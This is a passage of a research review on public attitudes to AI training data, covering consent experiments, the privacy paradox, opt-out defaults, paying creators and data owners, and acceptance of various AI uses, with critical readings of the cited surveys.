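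This near-unanimity can't be generalised to the British public, because most participants had experience of stroke, themselves or in the family, and the project's own team wrote the briefing. Doctors also ran the sessions, and hospital patients may find it hard to tell a doctor that stroke research is unacceptable. Kuo and colleagues had an unusual sample too. They recruited largely from a register of research volunteers, and 30 of their 41 participants had a chronic condition. Still, the stroke study shows that people can accept AI training without individual permission when they know the project, the purpose and who will hold the data. Some of the study's participants might well have opposed training "without asking first" in a general poll.

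"Company" and "public body" are also rough categories. In *Health data sharing in Germany*, 57% of respondents would share health data for medical research with health insurers and 43% with public research institutions, while 66% would refuse technology companies. Most Germans belong to statutory health funds, which they may see more as part of the health system than as businesses. Australians were less willing to take part if a scheme linked their health records to insurance records.

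### Chat logs, posts and cameras

Tran and colleagues designed a study around contextual integrity, but its results fit that theory worse than any others here. They showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which someone shared the users' conversations. The scenarios varied the recipient, the purpose, the topic of the conversations and the terms. Users rated how appropriate each scenario was, and the average was 37.6, apparently out of 100. There was no detectable difference in ratings between hospitals and big technology companies as recipients, or between advertising, fighting terrorism and training future AI models as purposes.

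Only the terms affected the ratings, and their effects were small. Leaving users uninformed lowered the rating by 4.2 points compared with asking for consent in advance, and failing to remove personal details lowered it by 2.0. Users rated scenarios in which they had been informed but not asked only 0.4 points lower than those in which they had been asked. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the figures don't support the emphasis Tran and colleagues place on asking first.

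Perhaps people think any sharing of their chats is wrong, whoever receives them. The study's design may also have hidden some effects. The median participant finished the whole survey in 17.5 minutes, which leaves at most 35 seconds for each of 30 similar paragraphs, and people who skim will miss a changed word. When asked directly, the same users did draw distinctions. On a 100-point scale, their average willingness was 63 to let a chatbot use their chat history to personalise its answers and 17 to let it use their email. This is close to what Nissenbaum's theory predicts, since the chatbot already has the chats and was never meant to have the email. They were also more willing to have their chats used to improve search results (48) than to make their social media posts more popular (27).

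The nearest experimental evidence on social media posts again comes from Grande and colleagues. Respondents were 0.20 points less willing to share social media communications than health records, and 0.28 points less willing to share the places they visit as recorded by public cameras. A simple division between public and private would suggest the opposite order, since anyone on the street can see where a person goes. But the uses in that experiment were medical research, care and marketing, and none of the experiments described here tested faces or voices as training data.

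### When a general answer misleads

Some people's answers hardly depend on the details. In the Australian experiment, 26.5% of respondents agreed to all 12 schemes and 8.1% refused all of them. Grande and colleagues found that 9.5% of Americans refused every scenario, and they used a statistical method to sort the rest into three groups by their answers. The groups differed much more in overall willingness than in which scenarios they preferred. Average ratings ranged from 1.6 in the most reluctant group to 4.2 in the most willing, whereas the best and worst combinations of features differed by only about 1.3 points for the sample as a whole. Sorting people by their answers tends to emphasise the gaps between groups, but the result is still a problem for any account in which context explains most of the variation. People seem to have a general attitude to sharing, which they adjust to the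 case.

A general yes or no describes people with strong attitudes reasonably well but is misleading for those in the middle, who were the largest group in the American data. It is most misleading when readers apply an answer about one kind of user to another. The European poll's question on training without permission was about technology companies, so its large majorities probably overstate opposition to a hospital doing the same. Loakman and Lin grouped several types of data in one question, although people may feel differently about a government report and a family video. Pollsters could cheaply measure how much the type of user matters by asking half their sample about a hospital and the other half about a technology company.

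## What do people count as consent, and do they use the choices they are given?

Asking permission made Americans more willing to share health data in one of the experiments above, but permission can mean a signature after a talk with a doctor, a click on terms that nobody reads, or a failure to object. Experiments suggest that lay people accept some things as consent that philosophers and lawyers would reject, and studies of behaviour suggest that most people leave settings unchanged. Together, these findings don't support the claim that users who never opt out have agreed to training, because everyone whom respondents judged to have consented in the experiments had said yes, whereas most people under an opt-out rule say nothing.

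### What makes consent valid

Consent changes what other people may do. It turns "a trespass into a dinner party", in a line by the legal theorist Heidi Hurd that Sommers (2020) quotes in *Commonsense Consent*. On the standard philosophical account, consent is valid only if the person is competent to decide, free to refuse, and aware of what they are agreeing to. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that competence and freedom are not enough if the person doesn't understand what they are authorising. DeGrazia and Millum base the duty to ask patients and research participants for consent on respect for autonomy, roughly a person's ability to run their life by their own values.

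Consent also applies only to the specific act a person agreed to, not to similar ones. American police who have permission to search a house for certain items, for example, may not use it to search for anything they like.

Each condition for consent can fail when a developer collects training data. A user may not know that the company trains on chats, or may be too young to consent. A freelancer who gets all her work through one platform can't easily refuse its terms. Someone who shared holiday photographs with friends has not agreed to let a company use those photographs to train an image generator.

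### When a yes rests on a lie

Sommers tested whether ordinary people share this account. She gave American adults, recruited online, short stories in which one person lies about something that the other considers decisive. In one story, a man with ankle pain would refuse an operation if his insurance didn't cover it. His surgeon knows that it doesn't but tells him that it does, and the man agrees. He has not validly consented on the standard account, but the 97 respondents rated his consent at 67 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, and 35% of them chose 100.

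Other lies had similar results. The average consent rating was 73 for a volunteer whom a researcher misled about the purpose of a study, and 82 for a man who let police in to look for drugs when they were looking for guns. Many of the groups had only about 50 members, but the same pattern appeared for five of the stories in a nationally representative sample of 231. Respondents didn't excuse the liars. When a married man told a woman who refused to sleep with married men that he wasn't married, they rated the wrongness of his behaviour at 85 out of 100 and her consent at 77.

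To test whether respondents only meant that the woman had said yes, Sommers compared a lie with a threat. In one version a woman agrees to sex because the man lies about being married, and in the other because he threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret. She says yes both times, but the average consent rating was 76 after the lie and 31 after the threat. Respondents evidently thought the threat took away her choice but the lie did not.

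Another experiment gives weaker support. A surgeon corrects a patient's bunion while she is under anaesthetic for something else. Some participants read that she had refused the bunion operation, and others that she had agreed to it because the surgeon lied about her insurance. The average consent rating was 8 after the refusal and 42 after the lie, so participants gave the deceived agreement some weight, but 42 is below the middle of the scale. Asked to vote as jurors, 60% of those who read about the lie said the surgeon had committed battery (touching someone without authorisation), compared with 69% of those who read about the refusal. Sommers's claim that large majorities think people can consent while deceived seems too strong for this case, which closely resembles the ankle operation.

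Sommers's last experiment tested which lies people think undo consent. The 604 participants each read one of several stories. In one, a volunteer lets a professor examine him in front of medical students because he wants to be useful. The professor either lies about whether the students will learn anything, or promises to examine his abdomen and examines his ears instead. Respondents thought the volunteer cared more about being useful than about which body part was examined, yet they saw less consent when the lie was about the body part. Sommers concludes that people treat some facts as essential to an act, whatever the individual cares about, and that the act's purpose is usually not one of them.

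That explanation would be circular if we could identify an essential fact only by seeing that lying about it defeats consent. In *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, Sommers (2023) therefore looked for an independent measure in how people describe actions. Only one of the two language tests she considered predicted judgments of consent.

None of these stories involved data. If people reason about data in the same way, they would say that a woman consented when she uploaded her medical letters to help cancer research, even if the company had lied and used them to build an advertising model. They would deny that she consented if the app had copied her contacts instead. This would be odd, because marketing was among the features that put people off most in the experiments on health records. But people can care about the purpose when they decide for themselves and still hold someone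 else to a decision made after being lied to about it. Asking whether users "consented" could therefore get a very different answer from asking whether they would have agreed had they known the truth, which is closer to what philosophers mean by consent.

### Agreeing without thinking or reading

A company seldom needs to lie outright if its users don't look at what they are accepting. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, tested whether carelessness makes a difference. In their first experiment, 364 Americans read about someone who agrees to surgery, sex or a police search. The person either thinks it through, could think it through but doesn't bother, or is incapable of doing so. The second and third experiments used an operation and the sale of a bracelet. Respondents rated the consent from 1 to 7:

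| | Thinks it through | Able to, but doesn't | Unable to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, sex or police search | 5.98 | 6.38 | 4.78 |
| Surgery that is wrong for the careless patient | 6.15 | 5.93 | 5.21 |
| Sale of a treasured bracelet | 5.84 | 4.80 | 2.75 |

In the first two experiments, respondents judged consent by whether a person was able to think, regardless of whether the person actually did. They still rated the consent of people who were unable to think above the midpoint of 4, so they doubted it but did not reject it.

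The bracelet story, however, suggests that carelessness can matter. In it, a woman in hospital lets a visitor sell her bracelet to a stranger. Carelessness lowered her rating by a full point and reduced the share of respondents who thought the bracelet now belonged to the buyer from 81% to 57%. This experiment deserves less weight because Demaree-Cotton and Sommers excluded half of the 303 participants, mostly for failing attention checks.

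In the version of the second experiment most relevant to a user faced with terms of service, the patient could have got crucial information about the operation but didn't. His rating fell between those of the careful patient and the incapable one and did not differ reliably from either, so the experiment doesn't settle whether people count this as consent.

Research on contracts addresses unread terms more directly. Wilkinson-Ryan's 2014 essay on the psychology of fine print describes boilerplate, the standard wording that customers can't negotiate, as ubiquitous and unread. She reports that most people see agreeing to boilerplate as less meaningful than agreeing to negotiated terms. They may still consider the agreement binding, though. In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine-Print Fraud*, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers ran four studies about customers who sign a contract without reading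 it after the seller has lied about its terms. Lay respondents, unlike legally trained ones, believed that the customer had consented and that the contract would be enforced as written.

The fine print also made respondents less inclined to complain, take legal action or warn other people. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers note that telling respondents about consumer protection law weakened this effect but didn't remove it. A chatbot company that gets few complaints about a training clause therefore can't assume its users are content. Some may dislike the clause but believe they signed away their right to object.

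People can have a fair idea of terms they haven't read. In *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, Ayres and Schwartz (2013) tested what Facebook users expected of the site's terms and found that they judged many provisions correctly, although a few were worse than they expected. Ayres and Schwartz suggest drawing attention to those few instead of hoping that customers will read everything. Under their proposal, the unexpected terms would normally be unenforceable if the seller gave no such warning.

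A chatbot company could apply this idea by asking a sample of users whether it trains on their conversations. If most wrongly said no, the clause allowing it would need a prominent warning. Users who answered correctly might still disapprove. Most German Meta users in the Gallup survey had heard of Meta's plans to use their data, but few wanted it to.

### The privacy paradox

Researchers use the term "privacy paradox" for the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. For example, *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) reviews studies in which privacy concerns only weakly predicted whether people joined a social network and how much they shared there. The gap challenges every poll on permission. If a large majority says AI developers should ask first, but hardly anyone uses the opt-out, perhaps people don't mind very much.

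Some of the best-known evidence comes from a field experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which in 2014 began a project to get its undergraduates to try Bitcoin (Stanford News, 2017). In *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2018) surveyed the students' views on privacy, then asked them for their closest friends' email addresses, offering a random half of the students a pizza in return. Among students not offered pizza, 5.3% protected their friends by giving only invalid addresses, compared with about 2.5% of those offered it, a fall of 54%. Students who had expressed strong views on privacy responded to the offer much as the others did.

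The World Economic Forum's *Would you give up your friend's privacy for pizza?* (2017) correctly reports that an overwhelming majority of students chose the pizza, but nearly 95% gave at least one valid address for a friend without being offered any. The offer changed the behaviour of about 3% of students. The experiment measured how carefully students treated their friends' data, and they may treat their own differently.

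The second part of the experiment is more relevant to AI training, because it concerns the layout of a choice. Students picked a digital wallet, the software that holds bitcoin, from a list in random order. The wallets differed in how well they hid transactions from the public, from the company running the wallet and from the government. Moving the most protective wallet out of first place cut the share of students who chose it:

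| Wallet that best hides transactions from | Listed first | Listed lower |
|---|---|---|
| The public | 78% | 65% |
| The company running the wallet | 29% | 15% |
| The government | 12% | 8% |

Some students did not read to the end of a short list, which suggests that they either cared little about government surveillance or expected the first option to be sensible.

*The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026), the paper's later version, concludes that telling people more about the trade-offs doesn't stop them from acting against their stated preferences. But the earlier figures show that information did change the students' choices. Half of the students saw extra information about the wallets, and among them the effect of list position fell from 18 percentage points to 8, both for privacy from the public and for privacy from the company. They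 were also more likely to choose wallets that hid transactions from the public and less likely to choose ones that hid them from the company.

According to several replies to the paradox, the gap exists but does not show indifference. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) cites scholars from various disciplines who hold that people care about privacy but have trouble acting on their preferences. The wallet list is a good example of how small the obstacle can be.

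People may also lack the information they need to choose. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, which presents an online field experiment, attributes the apparent inconsistency between people's privacy concerns and their behavior to uncertainty about risk. Someone who can't tell what will happen to their data has little basis for deciding how much effort to put into protecting it. This seems especially true of AI training, where a user can hardly know what a future model will do with one conversation.

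Others may leave a setting unchanged because they have given up. *Who sets the consent signal?* cites research in which protective behaviour online depended less on skill than on attitudes such as privacy cynicism, roughly the feeling that protection is pointless. An unchanged setting is therefore not enough to tell whether a user is content or resigned.

Social pressure can have a similar effect. In laboratory experiments described in the Scholars Strategy Network's profile *Roseanna Sommers*, almost everyone handed over their phone to be searched when asked. Far fewer people in a separate sample thought such a search reasonable. Reading participants their rights beforehand made little difference.

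Finally, people answering a survey are often judging what the rule should be for everyone, while people choosing a setting are deciding only for themselves. A student can believe that companies should have to ask before using anyone's contacts and still type in a friend's address, because refusing would mean giving up a pizza and wouldn't change what companies do. Most of the polls on AI training also asked about the rule for everyone.

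This last reply can't explain the whole gap. *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users* (2024) compared real and hypothetical versions of the same data-sharing request and still found some evidence of the paradox. Offering cash and being more open about the data each raised sharing in both versions, though cash had a smaller effect when the offer was hypothetical. Hypothetical answers therefore seem a reasonable guide to what makes people more or less willing to share, but a worse guide to how many will do so. Survey answers and behaviour are both imperfect evidence of what people prefer, because the order of a list affects what they choose much as the wording of a question affects how they answer.

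### What a default does

Suppose 70 of a chatbot's 100 users would refuse to let the developer train on their chats, and 30 would agree, but only one in ten of each group ever changes a setting. Under an opt-out rule, 7 of the 70 opt out, and the developer trains on the chats of the other 93 users. Under an opt-in rule, 3 of the 30 opt in, and the developer trains only on their chats.

| Rule | In the training set | Included but would refuse | Left out but would agree |
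|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | 93 | 63 | 0 |
| Opt-in | 3 | 0 | 27 |
| Everyone must answer | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The general formula shows what drives the difference. Let r be the share of users who would refuse and a the share who ever change a setting. The share in the training set is 1 − ra under opt-out and a(1 − r) under opt-in. Subtracting the second from the first gives:

(1 − ra) − (a − ra) = 1 − a

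The gap between the two rules does not depend on the users' opinions, r. In this example the gap is 90 users, and it would still be 90 if only 20 users objected to training.

The calculation assumes that people who object are no more likely to act than people who don't. They probably are more likely, since they have more reason to look for the setting. If 30% of the objectors acted instead of 10%, the opt-out rule would leave 79 people in the training set, 49 of them unwilling.

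Opt-out leads to more serious mistakes than opt-in, which is a good argument for opt-in. A developer can still ask the 27 willing people whom opt-in leaves out, but it can't easily remove 63 unwilling people's chats from a model it has already trained. A developer could object that 3 volunteers in 100 are too few to learn from and are probably unusual people. Requiring everyone to choose would avoid both problems in theory, but it would take up the attention of people already tired of cookie banners, and the MIT results suggest that the order of the buttons would influence some answers.

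### Opt-outs on five national webs

*Who sets the consent signal?* shows how strong defaults are in practice. In October 2026 its author, Marcin Lawenda, checked 3.4 million websites with Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German addresses for signals refusing AI training. The share with such a signal ranged from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic. The default setting of one shop platform, Shoptet, accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 70% of the Slovak ones. Without Shoptet's signal, the Czech share would fall to 0.8%, so the gap between the two countries is weak evidence that Czech website owners are more worried about AI than German ones.

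About 60% of Czech and Slovak Shoptet shops carried the signal. At the Polish platform IdoSell, which also refuses by default, 95% of shops blocked AI crawlers. Where owners had to switch on a refusal themselves, as at Cloudflare and Squarespace, at most 2.1% of sites had one. Shops differ from other websites in many ways, so the default may not explain the whole difference. The timing is stronger evidence that the default matters. In archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops, the refusal appeared on 23 between August and September 2026, and it is unlikely that 23 owners independently decided to refuse within a few weeks.

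These figures are biased because Lawenda took his lists of sites mostly from Common Crawl, a web archive that AI developers use heavily, and sites that block its crawler rarely appear there. He therefore also drew a random sample from the register of all Slovak web addresses. In that sample, 4.3% of sites opted out, compared with 2.9% on the Slovak list, and companies' defaults accounted for 30% of the opt-outs, compared with 71% on the list. Defaults still matter a great deal, but the "three quarters of opt-outs" figure applies to the Common Crawl lists, not the whole Slovak web.

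The study also covers websites rather than individual users. Some website owners pay staff to consider questions like opting out, which may be why 31% of the 131 most popular German sites did so. A person with a chatbot account has no such help but may need only one switch, whereas a website owner who writes the file by hand has to know which crawlers to name.

### What silence can show

If 7% of a chatbot's users opt out, at least 7% presumably object, provided that they set the switch themselves. It is much harder to tell what the other 93% want. The same figure would result if 7% objected and all of them opted out, or if 70% objected and one in ten of them did. To tell these cases apart, a developer would have to find out how many users saw the notice, understood it and could find the switch before training began. Meta, LinkedIn and the chatbot companies know who has left the setting alone,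 so they could ask a random sample of those users whether they know about the training and whether they want to stay in.

Silence is as ambiguous under an opt-in rule as under an opt-out rule. Chatbot users who never switch on sharing haven't necessarily rejected it, just as the 98% of Cloudflare's and Squarespace's customers who haven't switched on a refusal don't necessarily welcome AI training. Many in both groups have probably never seen the setting.

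Experiments on what ordinary people count as consent don't show that they count silence. Sommers's respondents accepted a yes given in ignorance, and Demaree-Cotton and Sommers's mostly accepted one given carelessly, but neither set of experiments tested someone who merely failed to object. An opt-out rule can still be defensible on other grounds, such as the public value of a medical model or the small risk to each person. A company that relies on the EU's "legitimate interest" ground, for example, has to defend the use itself, and can't do so by citing the number of users who didn't opt out.

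## Who do people think should be paid, and why?

In Britain, 67% of adults told YouGov that AI companies should have to pay creators whose content they have used. Views on paying everyone else are less clear. In an international survey, only 13% of those asked why AI's benefits should be shared gave the use of people's personal data as the reason.

### Paying creators

YouGov surveyed 2,221 British adults for Cambridge University Press & Assessment, according to InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results*. Only 9% said companies should not have to pay, and 24% took neither side. The publisher reports similar views in all age groups and regions.

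The sponsor owns content that developers might license, so it has an interest in the result. Its managing director, Mandy Hill, is also president of the Publishers Association and used the announcement to accuse big technology companies of stealing. As summarised, the question was about paying for what companies "have used", which makes the payment sound already owed. The wording also specified that companies would pay, so respondents could say yes at no apparent cost to themselves.

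Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reports that British voters support letting AI models learn from publicly available content such as blogs, news articles and images. CCIA, the technology trade association that sponsored the poll, cites it as support for loosening copyright. Each sponsor asked about the issue that suits it, access or payment, but the two results are compatible, since a person can want developers to have access to public content and also want them to pay for it. India's proposed compulsory licence would provide for both.

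In Australia, Minderoo Foundation's *Data Privacy Data Centres and Copyright* also reports that a majority supports a fair deal for creators, paid for by the companies that profit rather than by taxpayers.

Writers demand more than the public does. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which collects royalties for British writers, surveyed 13,574 of its members. Publishers Weekly reports that they did not necessarily oppose AI training, but 91% said it should require their permission, 96% fair payment and 87% credit. About 81% would welcome a collective licence, under which one body negotiates for many authors, and 72% wanted to keep a right to opt out. People join ALCS to collect money for the reuse of their writing, and ALCS would be an obvious candidate to run such a licence. The survey is good evidence of what organised authors will ask for, but it did not measure public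 opinion.

It may not even represent creators in general. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) includes a survey of 252 artists about what compensation they would consider fair. Only about 35% picked some form of payment, such as a flat fee or a share of revenue, while 20% would donate their work and 22% wanted no payment as long as nobody used the work for profit. Yet 61% of the artists saw AI models as a threat to art workers. The survey's format probably explains part of the contrast with ALCS, because the artists' options included giving their work away. But some of them object to anyone making money from the model, and a royalty would not meet that objection.

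### Three grounds for payment

People who agree that AI companies should pay may disagree about why, and the reason determines who gets the money:

| Ground | Who receives money | What the amount depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Wages for data labour | People whose work or data helped train the model | How much they contributed |
| Compensation for harm | People who lose work or income because of AI | How much they lost |
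| A share in a common inheritance | Everyone | How much AI earns |

A translator who has lost her clients to a model trained on her translations could claim payment on all three grounds. A lorry driver who never posted anything online but loses his job to a self-driving truck has no claim to wages, and a retired blogger whose posts are in the training data has no claim for harm.

The argument for wages is that training data took work to produce and developers got most of it for nothing. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) values this unpaid labour at billions of dollars. It concludes that if developers had to pay for it, even at low rates, only the richest organisations could afford to train models at current scale. That is only a practical objection, since an employer who can't afford wages still owes them. Payments would also be hard to deliver, because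 many web pages don't identify an author and developers would need more than a name to send the money.

Less obviously, compensation for harm can increase the harm. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells two creators' work alongside an AI trained on it, much as some stock photography sites do. A creator who leaves takes her training data with her, so the platform needs to keep her. If she earns money only from sales, the platform has to price creators' work so that people still buy hers. If it must also share its AI revenue with her, it can let her sales fall to zero and still keep her.

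Suppose the AI brings in $1,000 and the platform splits 30% of that equally between the two creators, so each gets $150. If staying on the platform costs the weaker creator $100, she will stay even though nobody buys her pictures. Without the AI money, she would leave.

In the model, the platform responds to compulsory payment by raising the price of creators' work, and the weaker creator's customers all switch to the AI, whose quality and price have not changed. Both creators end up with more money, while consumers are worse off. Whether the weaker creator is harmed depends on whether she cares more about income or about having an audience. The result depends on her being able to withdraw her data, so it applies to a platform that needs its contributors and much less to a developer that has already copied the open web.

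The common inheritance argument holds that the gains from AI belong to everyone, including people who never wrote anything online. Models learn from language, science and art that people built up over centuries, and nobody can say how much of a model's ability is due to any one person. The argument doesn't require tracing contributions or losses.

### Which ground people choose

In the eighth round of its Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,041 people in 64 countries why AI's benefits should be shared. It ran the survey with Windfall Trust, a group that works on sharing AI's economic gains. According to the project's report, *Built on Shared Knowledge*, 46% said it was because AI is built on shared human knowledge, 32% chose compensation for lost jobs, and 13% chose payment for personal data used without consent.

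Shared knowledge came first in every income group. Job losses came first in the Middle East and North Africa, with 50%, and in Europe, by 41% to 39%, though a two-point gap means little in a sample this size. The survey isn't representative of any country. It averaged 16 people per country, all recruited through Prolific and with reliable internet access, and 67% of respondents were under 35. People near the end of their careers might well give different weight to job losses.

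The figures don't fully support the Collective Intelligence Project's conclusion that the data-labour argument has little appeal to the public. Respondents gave one main reason, so someone who found all three convincing was counted as supporting only one. The data option also mentioned personal data and missing consent, so it describes a privacy complaint about as well as a claim for wages.

This is also why the 13% need not conflict with YouGov's 67%. YouGov asked whether companies should pay creators, whereas Global Dialogue participants were asked for the best reason to share AI's benefits widely. Someone can believe that a novelist should be paid for her novel and that a payment to all citizens should have some other justification than what they have posted online. The sums involved make this distinction reasonable. If developers set aside $10 billion a year, a million authors would receive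 $10,000 each, but eight billion people would receive $1.25 each, which few people would think of as wages.

Respondents' views on how to spend the money fit none of the three grounds perfectly. Asked which regions a global AI fund should serve first, 64% said the poorest, even if AI had not caused the poverty. That is an argument from need, which was not among the reasons offered. Given two futures in which AI does most tasks, 52% preferred guaranteed jobs and 39% a guaranteed income, so many would presumably not want to be in the position of the creator in Luo and colleagues' model.

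American support for sharing AI's wealth varies with the poll question. In Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*, nearly two-thirds said everyone should receive a direct financial benefit. The polling firm Verasight found 69% in favour of making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*. Support was 64% when the question named Senator Bernie Sanders as the plan's author, Gizmodo reports.

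But in Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), only 39.9% of 1,000 adults shown a list of seven ideas ticked a dividend for all Americans, funded by taxing AI companies and data centres. Free retraining got 37.3%, a difference within the margin of error. People approve of many things that they wouldn't pick from a list, so this lower figure is the better guide to their priorities, and the higher approval figures are the better guide to what voters would tolerate.

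On policy questions, Americans seem at least as interested in repairing harm as in owning a share. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports on 79 economic proposals, which respondents judged after reading short arguments for and against. CSAIP, a group that wants AI's gains to reach all Americans, found strong support for retraining and compensating workers affected by automation. Policies on jobs and skills did significantly better than those on taxes or ownership. CSAIP suggests that tax and ownership schemes are less familiar, which may partly explain the gap. A person can also think AI belongs to everyone and still want the money to go first to those who have lost their jobs.

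### What people think artists are owed

For *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2025) held an online art contest to study whom ordinary people credit for an AI-generated picture. Of the 432 American participants, 95 made a picture with the image generator DALL-E 3 and judged it; 169 made one, judged it and then judged four by other people; and 168 only judged other people's pictures. The makers of the ten best-rated pictures won $25 each.

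Participants were slightly inclined to call the artists in the training data authors of the picture, with an average of 0.58 on a scale where 0 is neutral and 3 is full agreement. The person who wrote the prompt scored 0.51, the model 0.03 and the company that built it −0.48. Participants also named everyone who should have the right to display or copy the picture:

| Who should have rights | For commercial use | For non-commercial use |
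|---|---|---|
| The person who prompted the model | over 60% | over 60% |
| Artists in the training data | about 50% | about 50% |
| The company | about 33% | about 41% |
| The model | about 19% | about 27% |
| Anyone | about 9% | 47–58% |

Lima and colleagues interpret this as support for compensating artists, but it is indirect support at best. The questions were about authorship and rights, and someone with the right to display a picture may never earn money from it. Participants had also read in the instructions that image generators learn from human-made pictures. Lima and colleagues acknowledge that this may have drawn attention to the artists, but argue that no accurate explanation of the technology could leave out that fact.

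Participants favoured themselves when they could win money, rating pictures they had made nearly two points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, than others rated the same pictures. They didn't favour themselves when asked who should hypothetically own the rights, with one borderline exception. The odds of granting artists the right to make commercial copies were about half as high among participants judging only their own picture as among those who had made none.

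No one had to give up any of the $25. Lima and colleagues suggest that people might support paying artists only when the money isn't their own, and the same doubt applies to the YouGov result. A follow-up study could test this by asking the winners to share their prize.

Some of the sympathy for artists may be dislike of AI. In Avery and Schuster's experiments, reported in *AI Artists on the Stand*, people judged whether a company's pictures infringed an earlier copyright. They were more likely to rule against the company if they thought an AI system rather than a human designer had made the pictures, even though the pictures were identical.

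### What people would pay, and what they would accept

Economists measure the value of personal data in two ways. Willingness to accept is the smallest payment a person would take to give something up, such as a discount for letting a chatbot developer train on her chats. Willingness to pay is the most she would spend to keep it, such as a surcharge for a plan that excludes her chats from training.

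People usually ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to keep it. One reason is that income limits what a user can pay but not what she can demand. People also tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. A user has further reason to ask a high price for her chats, because she can't take them back after training and doesn't know what the developer will earn from them. She may also refuse on principle to pay to protect something she thinks is already hers, in which case her willingness to pay is zero however much she minds its use.

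The law therefore affects whether the outcome depends on what people would accept for their data or what they would pay to withhold it. Suppose a user would want at least $20 a month to let a developer train on her chats but would pay at most $3 a month to prevent it, and the chats are worth $10 a month to the developer. If the developer needs her consent, it won't pay her $20, so her chats stay out of the training data. If it may train on them unless she pays to stop it, she won't pay the $10 it would want, so her chats go in, even though her preferences are the same.

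Sellers have a reason to exaggerate the lowest price they would accept, so experimenters often ask for a minimum price and then draw an offer at random. The seller is paid the offer if it is at least as high as her minimum. Naming a higher minimum can't raise the offer and may lose her a sale she wanted.

Years before chatbots were common, Benndorf and Normann (2018) used real money to buy personal data from participants in laboratory experiments. Those willing to sell asked for an average of 15 euros for their contact details and 19 euros for their Facebook data. About one participant in six would not sell, and a similar share sold for 2.50 euros or less.

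The best evidence on AI training concerns willingness to pay. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each made six choices between two invented subscription plans, or neither. The plans varied at random in price and in how the company would treat the user's conversations. A promise not to train on conversations made a plan 3.1 percentage points more likely to be chosen, and each extra dollar a month made it 1 point less likely, so the promise was worth about $3:

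| Promise | Value per month |
|---|---|
| No human reads the conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored content in answers | $6.46 |
| No training on the conversations | $2.97 |

For highly sensitive tasks, the value users placed on avoiding training rose to $4.35, and among the most concerned users it approached $7. Zou, who works for the company Profound, points out that training dominates the policy debate but was the feature that mattered least to users of the three tested. This is a useful correction to polls that ask only about training, since many people seem to worry more about a stranger reading their chats than about a model learning from them.

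The $2.97 probably understates how much people object to training. Zou left out the choices in which respondents rejected both plans, and those respondents may have included the strongest objectors. The figure is also an average of hypothetical choices, and it could come from everyone valuing the promise at $3 or from a few people valuing it at $30 and the rest at nothing. Above all, the figure measures what users would pay to keep their chats out of training, not what a developer would have to pay them for access.

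People will sometimes pay a lot for privacy protection when they know what they are getting. In an experiment on personalised AI, *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) found that participants bid, on average, close to the theoretically optimal amount for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. Few real products can make that guarantee.

The price also depends on who profits. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* describes an experiment with real payments for psychological data. Participants were less willing to sell, and held out for better terms, when they were focused on the buyer's chance to resell the data for profit. Neither bargaining nor the larger number of people who would see the data explained the effect. Participants apparently disliked the buyer's profit itself, as did many of the artists who did not want payment but opposed commercial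 use.

*Measuring Lay Reactions to Personal Data Markets* raises the possibility that money is a poor measure of how much people value privacy. That seems right for the one in six people who refused to sell their personal data in Benndorf and Normann's study. A payment scheme would offer them nothing unless it also let them refuse.

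## Which uses of AI do people accept, and when do they want a say?

AI models may screen people's job applications or read their medical scans even if those people kept their own data out of training. Surveys in the United States suggest that people accept AI for chores and paperwork but oppose letting it make serious decisions on its own. People also value having a human involved when a model judges them. American job seekers valued a right of appeal about as much when the AI made few mistakes as when it made many.

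### A hundred uses of AI

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compares the widest range of uses. Its 100 applications include 40 personal uses, 40 uses by organisations and 20 ways of treating AI systems themselves, such as insulting a voice assistant. The researchers recruited 600 Americans through Prolific, matched to the population by sex, age and political affiliation, and kept 589 after excluding those who failed attention checks, rushed or looked like bots.

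Each participant saw 12 applications at random, either all from personal life or all from organisations. They first reported their experience with each one. Then they ticked whichever of five qualities applied: it is risky, it creates benefit to someone, it is dishonest, it is unnatural, or it reduces accountability. Finally, they rated how acceptable it was on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. This selection runs from the best-rated use to the worst:

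| Use | Acceptability | Risky | Beneficial | Dishonest | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with daily office tasks | 5.88 | 15% | 76% | 8% | 8% | 34% |
| Detecting financial fraud | 5.60 | 33% | 67% | 3% | 17% | 21% |
| Drug discovery | 4.89 | 42% | 57% | 11% | 14% | 29% |
| Sorting emergency patients by urgency | 3.75 | 68% | 39% | 11% | 38% | 46% |
| Hiring without human review | 2.73 | 64% | 45% | 27% | 51% | 68% |
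| Criminal sentencing without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 20% | 39% | 50% | 62% |
| Deciding whether to launch nuclear bombs | 1.31 | 94% | 8% | 38% | 62% | 64% |

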